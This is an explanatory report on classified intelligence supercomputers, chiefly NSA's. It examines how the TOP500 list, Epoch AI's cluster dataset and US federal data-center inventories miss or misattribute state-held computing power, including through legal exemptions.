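# Classified intelligence supercomputers and the gaps they leave in public counts of national computing power

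## What intelligence agencies compute and why they keep the machines secret

Signals intelligence is intelligence gained by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for this work. Its computers go back at least to ABNER, a vacuum-tube machine that Sieg, in *NSA's Key Role in Major Developments in Computer Science*, dates to 1952. By the mid-1990s, according to a now-declassified article in NSA's internal journal, the agency had built "the largest single-site, single-mission supercomputer complex in the world". NSA made a similar claim publicly in *The extraordinary versatility and efficiency of electronic computers*, a web page archived in 2008 that places "the world's largest supercomputing facility" on the agency's campus.

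The NSA does not publish the speed of its classified supercomputers. Any national total of computing power based on a public inventory (an open list or estimate of capacity, such as a ranking, research dataset or official register) is therefore incomplete. Nearly all the documents describing this kind of computing are American, and other countries' agencies may divide their machines differently.

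### Codebreaking, sorting and AI

The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a study of American supercomputing, divides NSA's demand into intelligence processing and intelligence analysis, drawing on a paper by an NSA employee and two researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Intelligence processing turns an intercepted signal into something a person can understand. This can mean cleaning up the signal or rebuilding a damaged message, and it often means cryptanalysis, recovering the content of encrypted messages without being given the key. Intelligence analysis uses the output to try to piece together what an adversary intends. Much of this work involves very large, constantly changing graphs, which are networks of points and links, such as telephones and the calls between them. In 2005 these graphs were well beyond the largest commercial data mining.

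An intelligence agency's hardest computing problems depend on how foreign adversaries choose to communicate. The agency also has to solve them quickly, since a warning of an attack is of little use after the attack has happened. Because the agency cannot know in advance how much computing it will need, there is reason to expect it to hold more capacity than an average day requires.

In the mid-1990s cryptanalysis took most of that capacity. NSA used its supercomputers for mathematical research, for working out how unfamiliar ciphers operate, for developing attacks and for daily decryption, with a smaller portion left for signals processing and for protecting American ciphers. By March 2003 the agency was giving other work equal billing: Cotter (2003), in *NSA Overview*, listed cryptanalysis, natural-language processing and data management together as the tasks that test the limits of computation.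 (A list on a slide gives no shares, so it is weak evidence of how the machine time was really divided.)

Scientific programs such as weather models and weapons simulations multiply and add numbers with fractional parts, while signals intelligence mostly manipulates individual bits. The National Research Council found that "only a tiny percentage of problems" in signals intelligence used fractional arithmetic. Some of the problems split into pieces that separate processors can finish without exchanging data. Others need random access to enormous data held in memory and constant, unpredictable traffic between processors, and cipher designers try to make codebreaking a problem of this kind. The sources disagree about how much of the work splits easily. The National Research Council called that part "significant", but the NSA article of a decade earlier put the simplest such problems at a small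 fraction of the total. The balance matters in a search for hidden machines, because an agency could spread the easily split work over many ordinary buildings, whereas the rest needs one large, tightly connected computer.

Running AI models on classified material is the newer workload, though AI itself is not new to NSA. The agency's *The Next Wave (TNW)*, a page archived in 2013, included neural networks among its computing needs, and GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* reports that, according to NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba, the agency has used AI for decades and now wants access to all models. The main use under consideration is triage. In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026), David Imbordino, who heads NSA's cybersecurity directorate, describes AI tools that would evaluate scattered pieces of information much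 faster than present methods, which can take days or weeks. His remarks, made in September 2026, were about what the agency was "looking at" and what analysts would probably do soon, so they are poor evidence that NSA was already running a large AI workload.

The NSA also examines AI models built by outside developers. A June 2026 executive order directs national security agencies to create classified tests of AI hacking ability. Defense One reports that developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they release it to other trusted partners. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the agency scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. Such tests need AI hardware, but neither Defense One nor VandeHei makes clear whether the government or the developers own it.

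### Why the size of a machine is sensitive

NSA is fairly open about codebreaking in general but keeps the details secret. Under its *Classification Guide for Cryptanalysis* (2005), the fact that the agency successfully exploits commercial encryption products is unclassified, but the fact that it exploits a particular named product is top secret. The speed of a codebreaking machine is closer to that kind of detail, because a target can use it to work out which ciphers and key lengths are at risk.

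The calculation is short. A key of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values. If a cipher has no weakness to exploit, the attacker can only try keys until one works, and on average that takes half of them. A machine that tests *R* keys per second then needs an average time of

T = 2^(*k*−1) / *R*

so each extra bit doubles the search. Take a machine that tests about 420 billion keys per second. It finds a 56-bit key, the length in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) that the US government adopted in the 1970s, in a day on average. Now make the machine a thousand times faster. Since 2^10 is 1,024, the gain is worth almost exactly ten bits, and the new machine needs slightly more than a day for a 66-bit key.

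Given *R* and a guess at how long the agency would spend on one message, a target can solve the same formula for *k* and pick a somewhat longer key. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Under the rule of thumb they used, computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, so a thousandfold gain takes the agency 15 years. A well-informed target can cancel that gain by adding ten bits to the key.

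A careful target, however, will use a long key. Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* finds that ten million computers, each testing 100 billion keys per second, would need about 10^13 years to try every 128-bit key. Computers a thousand times faster would still need ten billion years. The exact size of an agency's machine therefore makes no difference against a sound modern cipher, and the simple calculation explains secrecy in the age of 56-bit keys better than it explains secrecy now.

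Computing power still matters in codebreaking because ciphers are often flawed. Blaze and colleagues assumed that there were no shortcuts, meaning attacks that take fewer steps than trying every key. They warned that cryptographers would call this "a rash assumption", and noted that every known public-key system (the kind that lets strangers agree on a key over an open line) is subject to shortcut attacks. If a shortcut reduces the work to about that of searching a 75-bit keyspace, the attacker's hardware again determines whether the attack is practical. They estimated that in 1996 such a search would take six years for an attacker with $10 million and 70 days for one with $300 million.

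In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies are withholding their methods. According to VandeHei, the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If breaking encryption depends on the amount of computing power available, an intelligence agency has good reason to hide how much it owns.

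A machine's speed is worth hiding for years because intercepted messages can be stored and decrypted later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces part of a December 2 warning in which NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. A government that learned the speed of a rival's new machine could work out which of its own old messages it should assume the rival has read.

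NSA (2011), a classification guide for research on quantum computers, gives three reasons for secrecy. The first is to deny adversaries the agency's assessment of, and plans for, large-scale development, and the others are to track rivals' progress and to protect American systems. The agency classified as top secret "the existence or nonexistence" of any plan to build a quantum computer big enough for codebreaking. It also classified the use of special facilities to produce the materials, because this would show how committed it was. The guide covers only quantum research, so extending it to ordinary supercomputers is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because a leaked briefing in *Secret Documents Reveal N.S.A. Campaign Against Encryption* includes "investment in high-performance computers" among methods it describes as "extremely sensitive and fragile". If NSA treats other large machines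 the same way, its silence about a machine is almost no evidence of whether the machine exists, since it would be equally silent about one it had never built.

Governments try to measure each other's computers. For a 2012 assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, brought together intelligence analysts and supercomputing specialists to review supercomputing in the United States and abroad, partly in classified sessions (ODNI 2012).

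The key-length argument does not apply to every machine. A rival who learned how many AI chips an agency uses to summarize intercepts could not use that number to work out which ciphers to abandon. The case for keeping such a cluster secret is therefore weaker, though an agency may still hide it to conceal its plans or out of habit.

### Units of computing power

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and an operation is typically one addition or multiplication. Numerical precision is the number of bits used for each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, and an 8-bit number holds only one or two. Chips do far more operations per second at low precision than at high precision, so a figure in FLOP/s means little without the precision.

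The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, uses the Linpack benchmark, which measures how quickly a machine solves a large system of linear equations at 64-bit precision. Most machines perform unusually well on this task. On ASC White, a nuclear-weapons computer of the early 2000s, Linpack reached 59 percent of the theoretical peak, while the real simulation codes typically reached between 1 and 12 percent. The National Research Council called the benchmark "somewhat misleading".

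An AI chip is a processor built for the low-precision matrix arithmetic used to train and run neural networks. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI hardware, adds up different models of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion doesn't account for how well a given program runs on each chip.

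### Four kinds of holding

These units do not capture the computing power of an agency's special-purpose machines, which have circuits designed for one family of tasks, such as testing encryption keys. Blaze and colleagues described a $200 chip with rewirable circuits that tested 30 million DES keys per second, a thousand times as many as a personal computer, and a $10 custom chip that tested 200 million. A chip that only tests keys performs no floating-point arithmetic, so its speed in FLOP/s is zero.

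General-purpose supercomputers run whatever program their owner loads, which could include Linpack. NSA has bought many from the American manufacturer Cray and helped develop one of them, the X1, as Cotter described. The agency has also used supercomputers to develop attacks that it then moved to special-purpose machines.

AI clusters owned by an agency would contain much the same chips that technology companies buy, which makes H100-equivalents the natural unit for them.

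The remaining kind is capacity that an agency rents in a classified cloud region. These regions are data centers that a commercial cloud company owns, keeps separate from its public cloud and has had accredited for secret government work. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company. The world total can therefore include a rented cluster under the company's name while the government's total omits it, and an analyst who then adds the cluster to the world total counts it twice.

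A secret machine is also different from a publicly known machine that does secret work. The US government's nuclear-weapons laboratories run classified simulation codes, but the size of their computing capacity is public. The National Research Council has published the makers, processor counts and peak speeds of their computers, and El Capitan, their best-known current machine, is in the TOP500.

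### The two questions

Hidden capacity is the computing capacity that states own or have reserved but that public inventories omit or credit to someone else. How large is it, and how far does it distort a baseline of state-held compute, the starting total against which governments would measure later changes, limits or declarations? State-held compute can mean only what a government owns, or it can also include what it has reserved for its exclusive use. Rented cloud capacity counts only under the broader definition.

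The same hidden machines can produce very different figures, depending on the measure used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that public inventories list 100 units of state-owned computing power and that another 25 are hidden. The undercount, meaning hidden capacity as a share of the state's true total, is 25/125, or 20 percent. Against a world total of 10,000 units, most of them owned by companies, the same 25 units are 0.25 percent. If the state later declared the hidden machines, its recorded holdings would rise by 25 percent without it buying any new chips.

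## Supercomputer rankings and the secret machines they did and did not record

The TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest computers on a single scale since 1993, so it is the obvious place to start a count of national computing power. The list has included some secret machines. It has a page for the NSA with seven computers dated 1993 to 1996, and an anonymous government machine ranked second in 1998. But its coverage of secret computers is uneven, and much of the unevenness comes from how its compilers gather entries.

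### How machines get onto the list

A small group of computer scientists publishes the TOP500 list every June and November. They rely on owners and manufacturers to voluntarily submit each machine's maker, model, location, processor count and Linpack speed. The Next Platform (2025) reports that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois stay off the list, even if they run Linpack while testing new machines. The Illinois center is a civilian institution, so absence from the list does not by itself indicate secret work.

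Under TOP500's submission rules, the compilers check a random sample of machines by asking whoever supplied the details to put them in touch with the site. This can catch a false entry, but it can't find a machine that nobody reported.

A secret machine could appear on the TOP500 list even if its owner never ran the Linpack benchmark. According to TOP500's description of its method, when the compilers have no full Linpack result, they can use a result from a smaller problem or the speed of the next smaller model. For a standard Cray of the 1990s, knowing that the site had one could be enough to list it.

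Linpack excludes some of the computers that an intelligence agency would most want to hide. To solve *n* equations, a machine must perform about 2*n*³/3 operations on 64-bit numbers, and its score is that count divided by the time taken. The rules ban methods that need fewer operations, that work at lower precision and correct the answer afterwards, or that imitate 64-bit arithmetic with integers. They also restrict the list to general-purpose systems, so a machine made of key-testing chips wouldn't qualify even if it could run the test. A cluster of AI chips can enter, but its score doesn't reflect the low-precision speed that its owner bought it for. TOP500's *About* defends the single test as the easiest way to make manufacturers, countries and sites compete.

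The list also has only 500 places, and it ranks individual machines rather than owners. The slowest machine on the November 2026 list reached 2.857 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s), according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). An agency with a hundred separate machines of 2.8 petaflop/s each would not appear on the list, even though its machines would together have about four-fifths of the power of the one in 12th place.

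Machines also drop off the list while they are still in use. TOP500's *Highlights* (2007) notes that the slowest machine on the November 2007 list would have ranked 255th six months earlier, so one update pushed out roughly 245 computers. To stay on the list, an owner has to keep submitting new machines.

### NSA's machines in the 1990s

The fullest public account of NSA's computers in that decade comes from a different list, which Gunter Ahrendt posted from the University of Western Australia. He ranked computing sites by the combined speed of their machines. His unit was the speed of a one-processor Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer of the late 1980s, on a NASA benchmark. May (1994), in *NSA and CSS Computer Resources*, copied the top of the July 1994 edition to a cryptography mailing list. In that edition, Ahrendt put Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory first with 380.82 units and NSA headquarters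 at Fort Meade, Maryland, second with 196.1. Los Alamos, the American nuclear-weapons laboratory, was third with 146.41, and an NSA site in Dallas was fourth with 142.08.

The two NSA sites together had 338.18 units, 89 percent of the leader's total and more than twice that of Los Alamos. Ahrendt also expected four more Crays, worth another 142.08 units, to arrive in Dallas in the second quarter of 1995. They would have raised the agency's total to 480.26, well above the Japanese laboratory's 1994 total.

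NSA had spread this capacity over many machines, though. Ahrendt rated the agency's fastest computer on his list, a CM-5 made by the American company Thinking Machines, at 44.8 and the Japanese laboratory's main machine at about 357. An agency could therefore be near the top of the world in total capacity without owning a computer near the top of a ranking of individual machines.

The ratings are rough because Ahrendt usually scaled up a benchmark result for a few processors to the size of the full machine. For the Cray C916, which had 16 processors, he multiplied a one-processor result by 16. For the Japanese machine he multiplied a two-processor result by 70, which assumes that 140 processors lose no more time to coordination than two do. The ratings may therefore overstate the laboratory's lead over NSA.

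Ahrendt gave models, processor counts and memory sizes for the machines already in place, but the list as May posted it has no source for NSA's inventory. The last entry for headquarters is a future machine called the SMPP-2, with NSA listed as the maker. Ahrendt expected it in the last quarter of 1996 and rated it at 7,407.05 units, more than 19 times the total of the leading site. He marked the rating with a question mark, his sign for a guess from peak speeds, and left it out of the headquarters total. Because the rating is a guess about a future machine, it cannot support an estimate of what NSA owned, and its two decimal places are only a result of the arithmetic.

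The installed machines are more useful, because they allow a comparison with the TOP500's page for NSA.

| Machine | Ahrendt, both NSA sites, July 1994 | TOP500's page for NSA, 1993–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Cray C916 | 7 | 1 |
| Cray Y-MP with 8 processors | 4 | 1 |
| Thinking Machines CM-5 with 512 processors | 1 | 1 |
| Cray M98 and Cray-3 | 2 | 0 |
| Intel Paragon | 0 | 2 |
| Cray J916 | 0 | 1 |
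| AlphaServer 8400 | 0 | 1 |

Ahrendt's inventory and the TOP500's NSA entries have one C916, one Y-MP and the CM-5 in common. These account for 88.32 of Ahrendt's 338.18 units, or 26 percent. If his inventory was right, about three-quarters of NSA's capacity never appeared on the TOP500 under the agency's name, though some of it may have been listed anonymously. Ahrendt also missed the two Paragons, which date from 1994. The J916 and the AlphaServer are absent from his inventory because they came after it. The two lists were not fully independent, since the TOP500's compilers drew on Ahrendt's work for their earliest version.

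The compilers knew that their information on NSA was poor. TOP500's *National Security Agency, Fort Meade, Maryland* (1996) gives the site a total of 156.471 gigaflop/s (billion FLOP/s), but the seven machines on the agency's page add up to only 61.1. A Cray T3D with 1,024 processors, which the compilers believed was the largest T3D ever built, probably accounts for much of the gap. They had seen benchmark results from a T3D of that size, run before the machine went to a "classified" site, which they believed was Fort Meade.

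The benchmark results are good evidence that the machine existed. The buyer's identity is less certain. The compilers were sure the site was one of the ten largest in the world, but they warned that their count of its computers might be wrong. Ahrendt rated smaller T3Ds at 12 units for every 128 processors. At that rate, this machine would have been worth 96 units, about half the total he had counted at headquarters in 1994.

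### Entries without an owner

In the late 1990s the fastest classified machines on the list had no named owner. The Los Angeles Times' *THE Top 10 Computing Powerhouses* reproduces the top ten from November 1997. A Cray T3E belonging to the "U.S. government", with a note that its location is classified, ranks second behind ASCI Red at the Sandia nuclear-weapons laboratory.

By June 1998 a newer T3E with 1,080 processors ranked second at 891 gigaflop/s, and TOP500 lists its site only as "Government". What seems to be the same machine, now with 1,084 processors, ranked second again that November. Its later TOP500 record shows that it then fell a few places with each list and was tenth by November 2000.

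The June 1998 entry includes the size of the problem, 259,200 equations. By the formula above, solving them takes about 1.16 × 10^16 operations, or 3.6 hours at 891 gigaflop/s. The secret computer apparently ran a public benchmark for that long, perhaps while it was still at the factory.

Publishing these speeds may have revealed little, even if speed is one of the things a codebreaking agency most wants to hide. The T3E was a commercial product, so anyone who knew the number of processors could estimate its speed, and a 64-bit Linpack score is a poor guide to how quickly a machine tests encryption keys. Withholding the owner's name may have been enough protection, because a rival could not tell whether the computer was breaking codes or doing some other secret job. Outside analysts cannot tell either, because nothing in these entries ties the machines to NSA.

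In *U.S. government has world's six fastest computers*, Daukantas counted 75 US government systems on the November 2000 list, of which 17 were classified. Seven months later, Daukantas's *85 U.S. federal supercomputers among world's top 500* reported 85 systems, of which 30 were classified. The classified share of the government's machines had risen from 23 to 35 percent. The increase could reflect new purchases or a change in how owners described machines they already had.

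An anonymous machine on the TOP500 list is already in the public inventory, so it is not hidden capacity in the sense used here. Anyone who adds an estimate of "classified computing" to a TOP500 total risks counting such machines twice.

The practice extended beyond the United States. In November 2007 a Hewlett-Packard cluster at an unnamed Swedish government agency entered the list in fifth place, with 102.8 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s), about 1.5 percent of the combined speed of all 500 machines. TOP500's record for the site gives 13,728 processor cores but no city, and the manufacturer's announcement, HP (2007), does not name the customer. Sweden's signals-intelligence agency, the National Defence Radio Establishment (FRA), is the obvious candidate, since few other Swedish agencies would want both that much computing power and anonymity. But this is a guess based on motive,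 and neither TOP500 nor HP offers evidence for it.

Other secret entries on the same list were far smaller. TOP500 ranked one "Classified" site 309th, with 7.78 teraflop/s, and another 323rd, with 7.50. It also recorded 7.61 teraflop/s for a machine at a site called "Defense Classified". The leader that November reached 478.2 teraflop/s. The machines in 309th and 323rd place used Gigabit Ethernet, a type of network common in ordinary offices and best suited to work that is easily split up. Neither machine was ranked on any later list.

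Another large machine, a Cray CS-Storm at an undisclosed US government site, ranked tenth in November 2014 with 3.57 petaflop/s, according to TechRadar's *The most powerful supercomputers in the world*. It was about a tenth as fast as the leader, China's Tianhe-2. In November 2026, every computer in the top ten had a named owner.

The decline in classified entries therefore came after June 2001, although NSA seems to have stopped submitting machines after 1998. Part of the decline is explained by how quickly machines drop down the list. The Swedish cluster fell from 5th place to 68th in three years, so if an agency stops submitting new machines, its old ones soon disappear from the list.

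The agencies' reasons for stopping are harder to establish. They may have stopped as part of a general tightening of secrecy after the attacks of September 2001, but the only evidence for that is the timing. They may also have spent more on special-purpose machines, which the list doesn't accept, or on computers whose strengths Linpack doesn't measure. Fewer entries mean that the agencies reported less, but they may have owned as much computing power as before or much more.

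### El Capitan and other listed machines that do secret work

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the second-fastest computer on the November 2026 list, at 1.809 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s). It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and is used mainly for classified weapons simulation.

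The weapons laboratories have listed the machines they use for nuclear weapons work by name for at least 25 years. ASCI White led the list in June 2001, and Daukantas wrote that it and three other Energy Department machines in the top ten simulated the aging of nuclear weapons. Two later Livermore machines, Sequoia and Sierra, did similar work and were also listed by name. So the "classified" label on a TOP500 entry refers to the customer rather than the programs the machine runs.

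The government has less reason to hide these computers than a codebreaking machine. A rival who knows a codebreaking machine's speed can respond by choosing longer encryption keys, but knowing El Capitan's speed reveals little about the design of any particular warhead. Advertising that speed may even be useful, because the United States relies on simulation to keep its weapons working without test explosions, and a very fast computer is visible evidence that it can do so.

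As a baseline for state-held compute, the TOP500 therefore covers the Energy Department fairly well but the intelligence agencies poorly. Three Energy Department machines, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, together reach 4.17 exaflop/s, or 21 percent of the list's combined speed. Because El Capitan is already on the list, adding an estimate of secret computing that includes the weapons laboratories would count it twice.

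### Are the world's fastest computers secret?

In 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, topped the TOP500 list and became the first machine on it to pass one exaflop/s. Simon McIntosh-Smith, of the University of Bristol, told *New Scientist* that some American security forces "have things which would put them at the top". The World Economic Forum's *These are the world's top 10 fastest supercomputers* repeats the remark but cites no machine or measurement to support it, so it should be treated as an informed opinion.

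Past rankings make it plausible that a classified computer could be among the world's fastest and not appear on the TOP500 list. A classified computer ranked second in the world in 1997 and 1998, when its owner was willing to list it. Even the fastest computer can be missing from the list for a time, as China's LineShine was "previously unlisted" when it entered in first place in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

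The evidence about NSA in the 1990s shows a large total amount of computing power rather than a single record-breaking machine, and none of the classified entries with known ranks placed higher than second. Frontier cost $600 million, filled 74 cabinets and needed 6,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. A secret machine made from similar parts would have needed comparable money, space and cooling to beat it on Linpack.

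A computer designed for NSA's kind of work could easily beat Frontier at codebreaking and still do worse on Linpack, the benchmark that determines TOP500 rank. McIntosh-Smith could therefore be right about the agencies' capability even if no hidden machine would lead the list.

Which machine ranks first matters less for a national total than it seems to. One hidden machine as fast as Frontier is now, at 1.353 exaflop/s, would add about 7 percent to the combined speed of the November 2026 list. Ten hidden machines, each with a fifth of Frontier's speed, would add twice as much, though none would come close to first place.

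### The November 2026 list

The latest list had 27 new systems, down from 45 a year earlier, and TOP500 (2026) describes this as the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The top ten were the same as in June. ServerNews gives the combined speed of all 500 machines as 19.57 exaflop/s, up 4.4 percent in six months. In the six months to November 2007, combined speed rose 42 percent.

The United States had 163 systems on the TOP500 list and China had 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China's count is low partly because many Chinese operators have stopped submitting their machines, so it doesn't show how many supercomputers the country owns.

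Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the shortage of new entries to AI data centers, which are absorbing the new hardware. Most of the largest corporate AI clusters are not on the list. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is an exception that gives a rough idea of what is missing. Its 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips reach a Linpack speed of 561.2 petaflop/s, or about 39 teraflop/s per chip.

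By 2024 the AI company xAI reportedly had 100,000 H100s in a cluster called Colossus. At Eagle's speed per chip, Colossus would reach 3.9 exaflop/s, nearly twice the speed of LineShine and a fifth of the total for all 500 listed machines. Its true score would probably be lower, because larger clusters tend to lose more time to communication. Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each in the same year, and by the same arithmetic either would still be in the top ten in November 2026.

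These companies probably leave their clusters off the list because they see little point in taking a whole cluster out of service for hours to run a 64-bit test that has almost nothing to do with training AI models. Secrecy isn't the reason, since they have published the number of chips. An intelligence agency with a large AI cluster would have the same reason to skip the test, in addition to its wish for secrecy. The TOP500 is therefore close to useless for finding government AI clusters, and research datasets that track such clusters directly are a better source.

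## Research datasets and government registers, and what they leave out

The main attempt to list AI clusters directly was GPU Clusters, a dataset that Epoch AI has since retired. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used it to find that the share of the world's AI hardware owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to about 15 percent in 2025. Anyone estimating state-held compute is likely to start from that figure.

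### How Epoch AI found its clusters

Pilz and colleagues worked from public information. They searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day steps, and collected more than 20,000 web pages. A language model identified about 2,500 possible clusters, which the researchers then checked by hand. They also used company announcements, a list of notable AI models and ten years of TOP500 entries. They calculated the number of AI chips in each TOP500 machine by dividing its reported number of accelerator cores by the number of cores per chip. The resulting dataset has 501 clusters from 2019 to 2025 and another 225 from earlier years.

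A cluster qualified only if it contained AI chips, stood on a single campus and reached at least 1 percent of the peak speed of the largest cluster known when it started up. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) sets a fixed threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents for clusters built after 2024. An agency with 20,000 H100s spread over 25 sites of 800 each would not appear, even if it announced every site. The requirement for AI chips also excludes supercomputers that run entirely on ordinary processors and machines built to test encryption keys.

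Pilz and colleagues compared the dataset with estimates of chip production and sales and concluded that it covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covered 43 percent of Meta's capacity, 20 percent of Microsoft's, none of Apple's, and less than 4 percent of the TPUs that Google designs for itself. Coverage was better for the most prominent machines, and the dataset included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. Estimating coverage this way requires an independent figure for an owner's total capacity, which no intelligence agency publishes.

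In the ownership result, a cluster is "public" if a government body or university owned it, so governments alone owned less than 15 percent of the capacity outright. Projects with mixed ownership or substantial government funding are in a separate category, and rented chips are counted under their owner.

Public computing grew even as its share fell. Epoch AI found that the combined power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, which compounds to 34-fold over six years. Company clusters grew 2.7-fold a year. If both rates had continued from March 2025 to December 2026, the public share would now be about 8 percent.

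Epoch AI now marks the dataset as deprecated and refers readers to its Frontier Data Centers database, which covers individual sites and their users and includes satellite analysis. Satellite images can show unannounced buildings, so the newer method could in principle find a government site that a web search would miss, but the images do not show who uses the computers inside.

### Are governments more open than companies?

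Pilz and colleagues thought their dataset probably covered government clusters "much better than industry systems", because governments tend to be more open about their projects. If they were right, the public share of all AI computing, including the large part the dataset missed, was below 15 percent.

The assumption holds for the US Energy Department, whose laboratories announce their supercomputers by name. The costs are also public, at about $200 million for Summit, the leading AI cluster of 2019, and $600 million for El Capitan. The assumption also holds for universities and civilian research centers, since scientists need to know about a machine to apply for time on it. It fails for NSA and any other agency that keeps its computers secret. It holds for only part of the Defense Department, which names the supercomputers its research laboratories share but also includes NSA.

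The assumption is hard to test for China because readers of the public dataset can't check who owns a Chinese cluster. Epoch AI removed the names and source links from its Chinese entries and rounded their numbers to one significant figure, so a cluster of 14,000 chips is listed as 10,000. It did this to protect its sources, after reports that attention from American think tanks had made Chinese owners less open.

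A short calculation gives the effect of a failure on the 15 percent. Let *p* be the public share within the dataset, *C* the fraction of all the world's AI capacity that the dataset covers, and *c* the fraction of public capacity that it covers. Dividing the dataset's public capacity by *c* gives the true public capacity, and dividing its total by *C* gives the world total. The true public share is therefore

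s = *p* × *C* / *c*

This example assumes that the published public share (*p*) is 15 percent and that the dataset's overall coverage (*C*) is also 15 percent, the middle of the estimated range. The true public share is then 15 percent only if the dataset's coverage of public computing power (*c*) is 15 percent too. If the dataset instead covers 60 percent of the clusters that public bodies are open about, a hypothetical figure, and there are no secret clusters, the true share is 3.75 percent. If secret agencies own as much computing power as all the open public bodies combined, *c* drops to 30 percent and the true share doubles to 7.5 percent, which is still half the published figure.

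To bring the true share back up to 15 percent, the secret clusters would need three times the capacity of the open ones. In March 2025 the American clusters in the dataset had a capacity of 850,000 H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of the total. On these assumptions the secret clusters would also have needed roughly 850,000. It is hard to believe they were that large, because they would have had more than four times the capacity of Colossus, the largest cluster known at the time, and their hardware would have cost about $30 billion at Colossus's estimated price.

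As a share of the world's AI computing, 15 percent is more likely to be too high than too low. It is a much less reliable guide to how much computing states own. In the 7.5 percent case, half of all state-owned capacity is secret, and a more thorough search for announcements would find none of it.

### American data-center inventories

A government can order its agencies to list their computers, so it doesn't have to search the web for them. In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, began a program to close surplus federal data centers. *Update to Data Center Optimization Initiative (DCOI)* (Kent, 2019) required 24 large agencies to send OMB a yearly inventory of every data center they ran or others ran for them. Its performance measures included energy metering, unplanned outages and the number of underused servers, but not computing speed, so a supercomputer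 in the inventory would have looked like any other data center.

The Defense Department is one of the 24 agencies. The statute behind the inventory, in the U.S. Code's *Management and Promotion of Electronic Government Services*, applies to each agency and "all associated components", which include NSA. NSA's data centers therefore belonged in the inventory unless someone exempted them. The CIA and ODNI are not part of any of the 24, so the law never applied to them.

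The exemption is broad. The Director of National Intelligence and the secretary of defense "may waive the applicability to any national security system" of any part of the law if they judge that doing so serves national security. A federal definition of such a system, reproduced by OpenJurist, includes government systems whose use "involves intelligence activities" or "cryptologic activities related to national security", so it covers codebreaking computers. The version Congress passed in 2014, in *113th Congress Public Law 283*, also includes systems that contractors operate.

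Whoever grants a waiver must explain it to four congressional committees within 30 days, but the statute does not require the explanation to be published. An outsider who saw only a total for the Defense Department could not tell whether it included NSA.

An earlier law, which Congress passed in 2011 specifically for the department's data centers, came closer to measuring capacity. The provision, now in the U.S. Code, required the department's plan to include ways of reporting the space, power and cooling at every site where the computing equipment drew more than 100 kilowatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and the network. The 100-kilowatt threshold therefore equals about 80 H100s, far below Epoch AI's threshold of 1,000.

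The 2011 law lets the chief information officers of the Defense Department and the intelligence community "jointly exempt" whichever "intelligence components" they consider appropriate, as long as the money comes through the National Intelligence Program. That program pays for intelligence that serves the government as a whole, including much of NSA's work. An agency's own overseers could therefore remove it from the register most likely to reveal its capacity.

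Changes of definition also removed facilities from the inventory. Kent stopped requiring agencies to list small server closets and ruled that private cloud services "are not data centers" for this purpose. HSToday reports that a narrower definition dropped about 2,000 facilities from federal reporting, although many would keep operating. A count based on the inventory would therefore have fallen even if the government had shut down no computers.

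Kent also let agencies request exemptions for high-performance computers from the targets for closing data centers and, in rare cases, from the targets for running them more efficiently. Agencies still had to list the sites. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that by June 2021 OMB's inventory had a column for the exemptions OMB had approved.

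The inventory law expired in 2022. Congress revived it in December 2023 but replaced the rules on consolidation with standards for security and reliability, as the government's council of chief information officers explains in *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act*. Martorana's (2025) *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* told agencies how to meet the standards. Its definition of a data center includes "high-performance computing devices" and covers sites that contractors run for an agency.

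Martorana generally excluded commercial data centers whose only connection to an agency is a cloud service sold to "a wide variety of customers". A classified cloud region has only a few government customers, so that exclusion may not apply. The region could still be excluded under a national-security waiver, or because its customer is the CIA.

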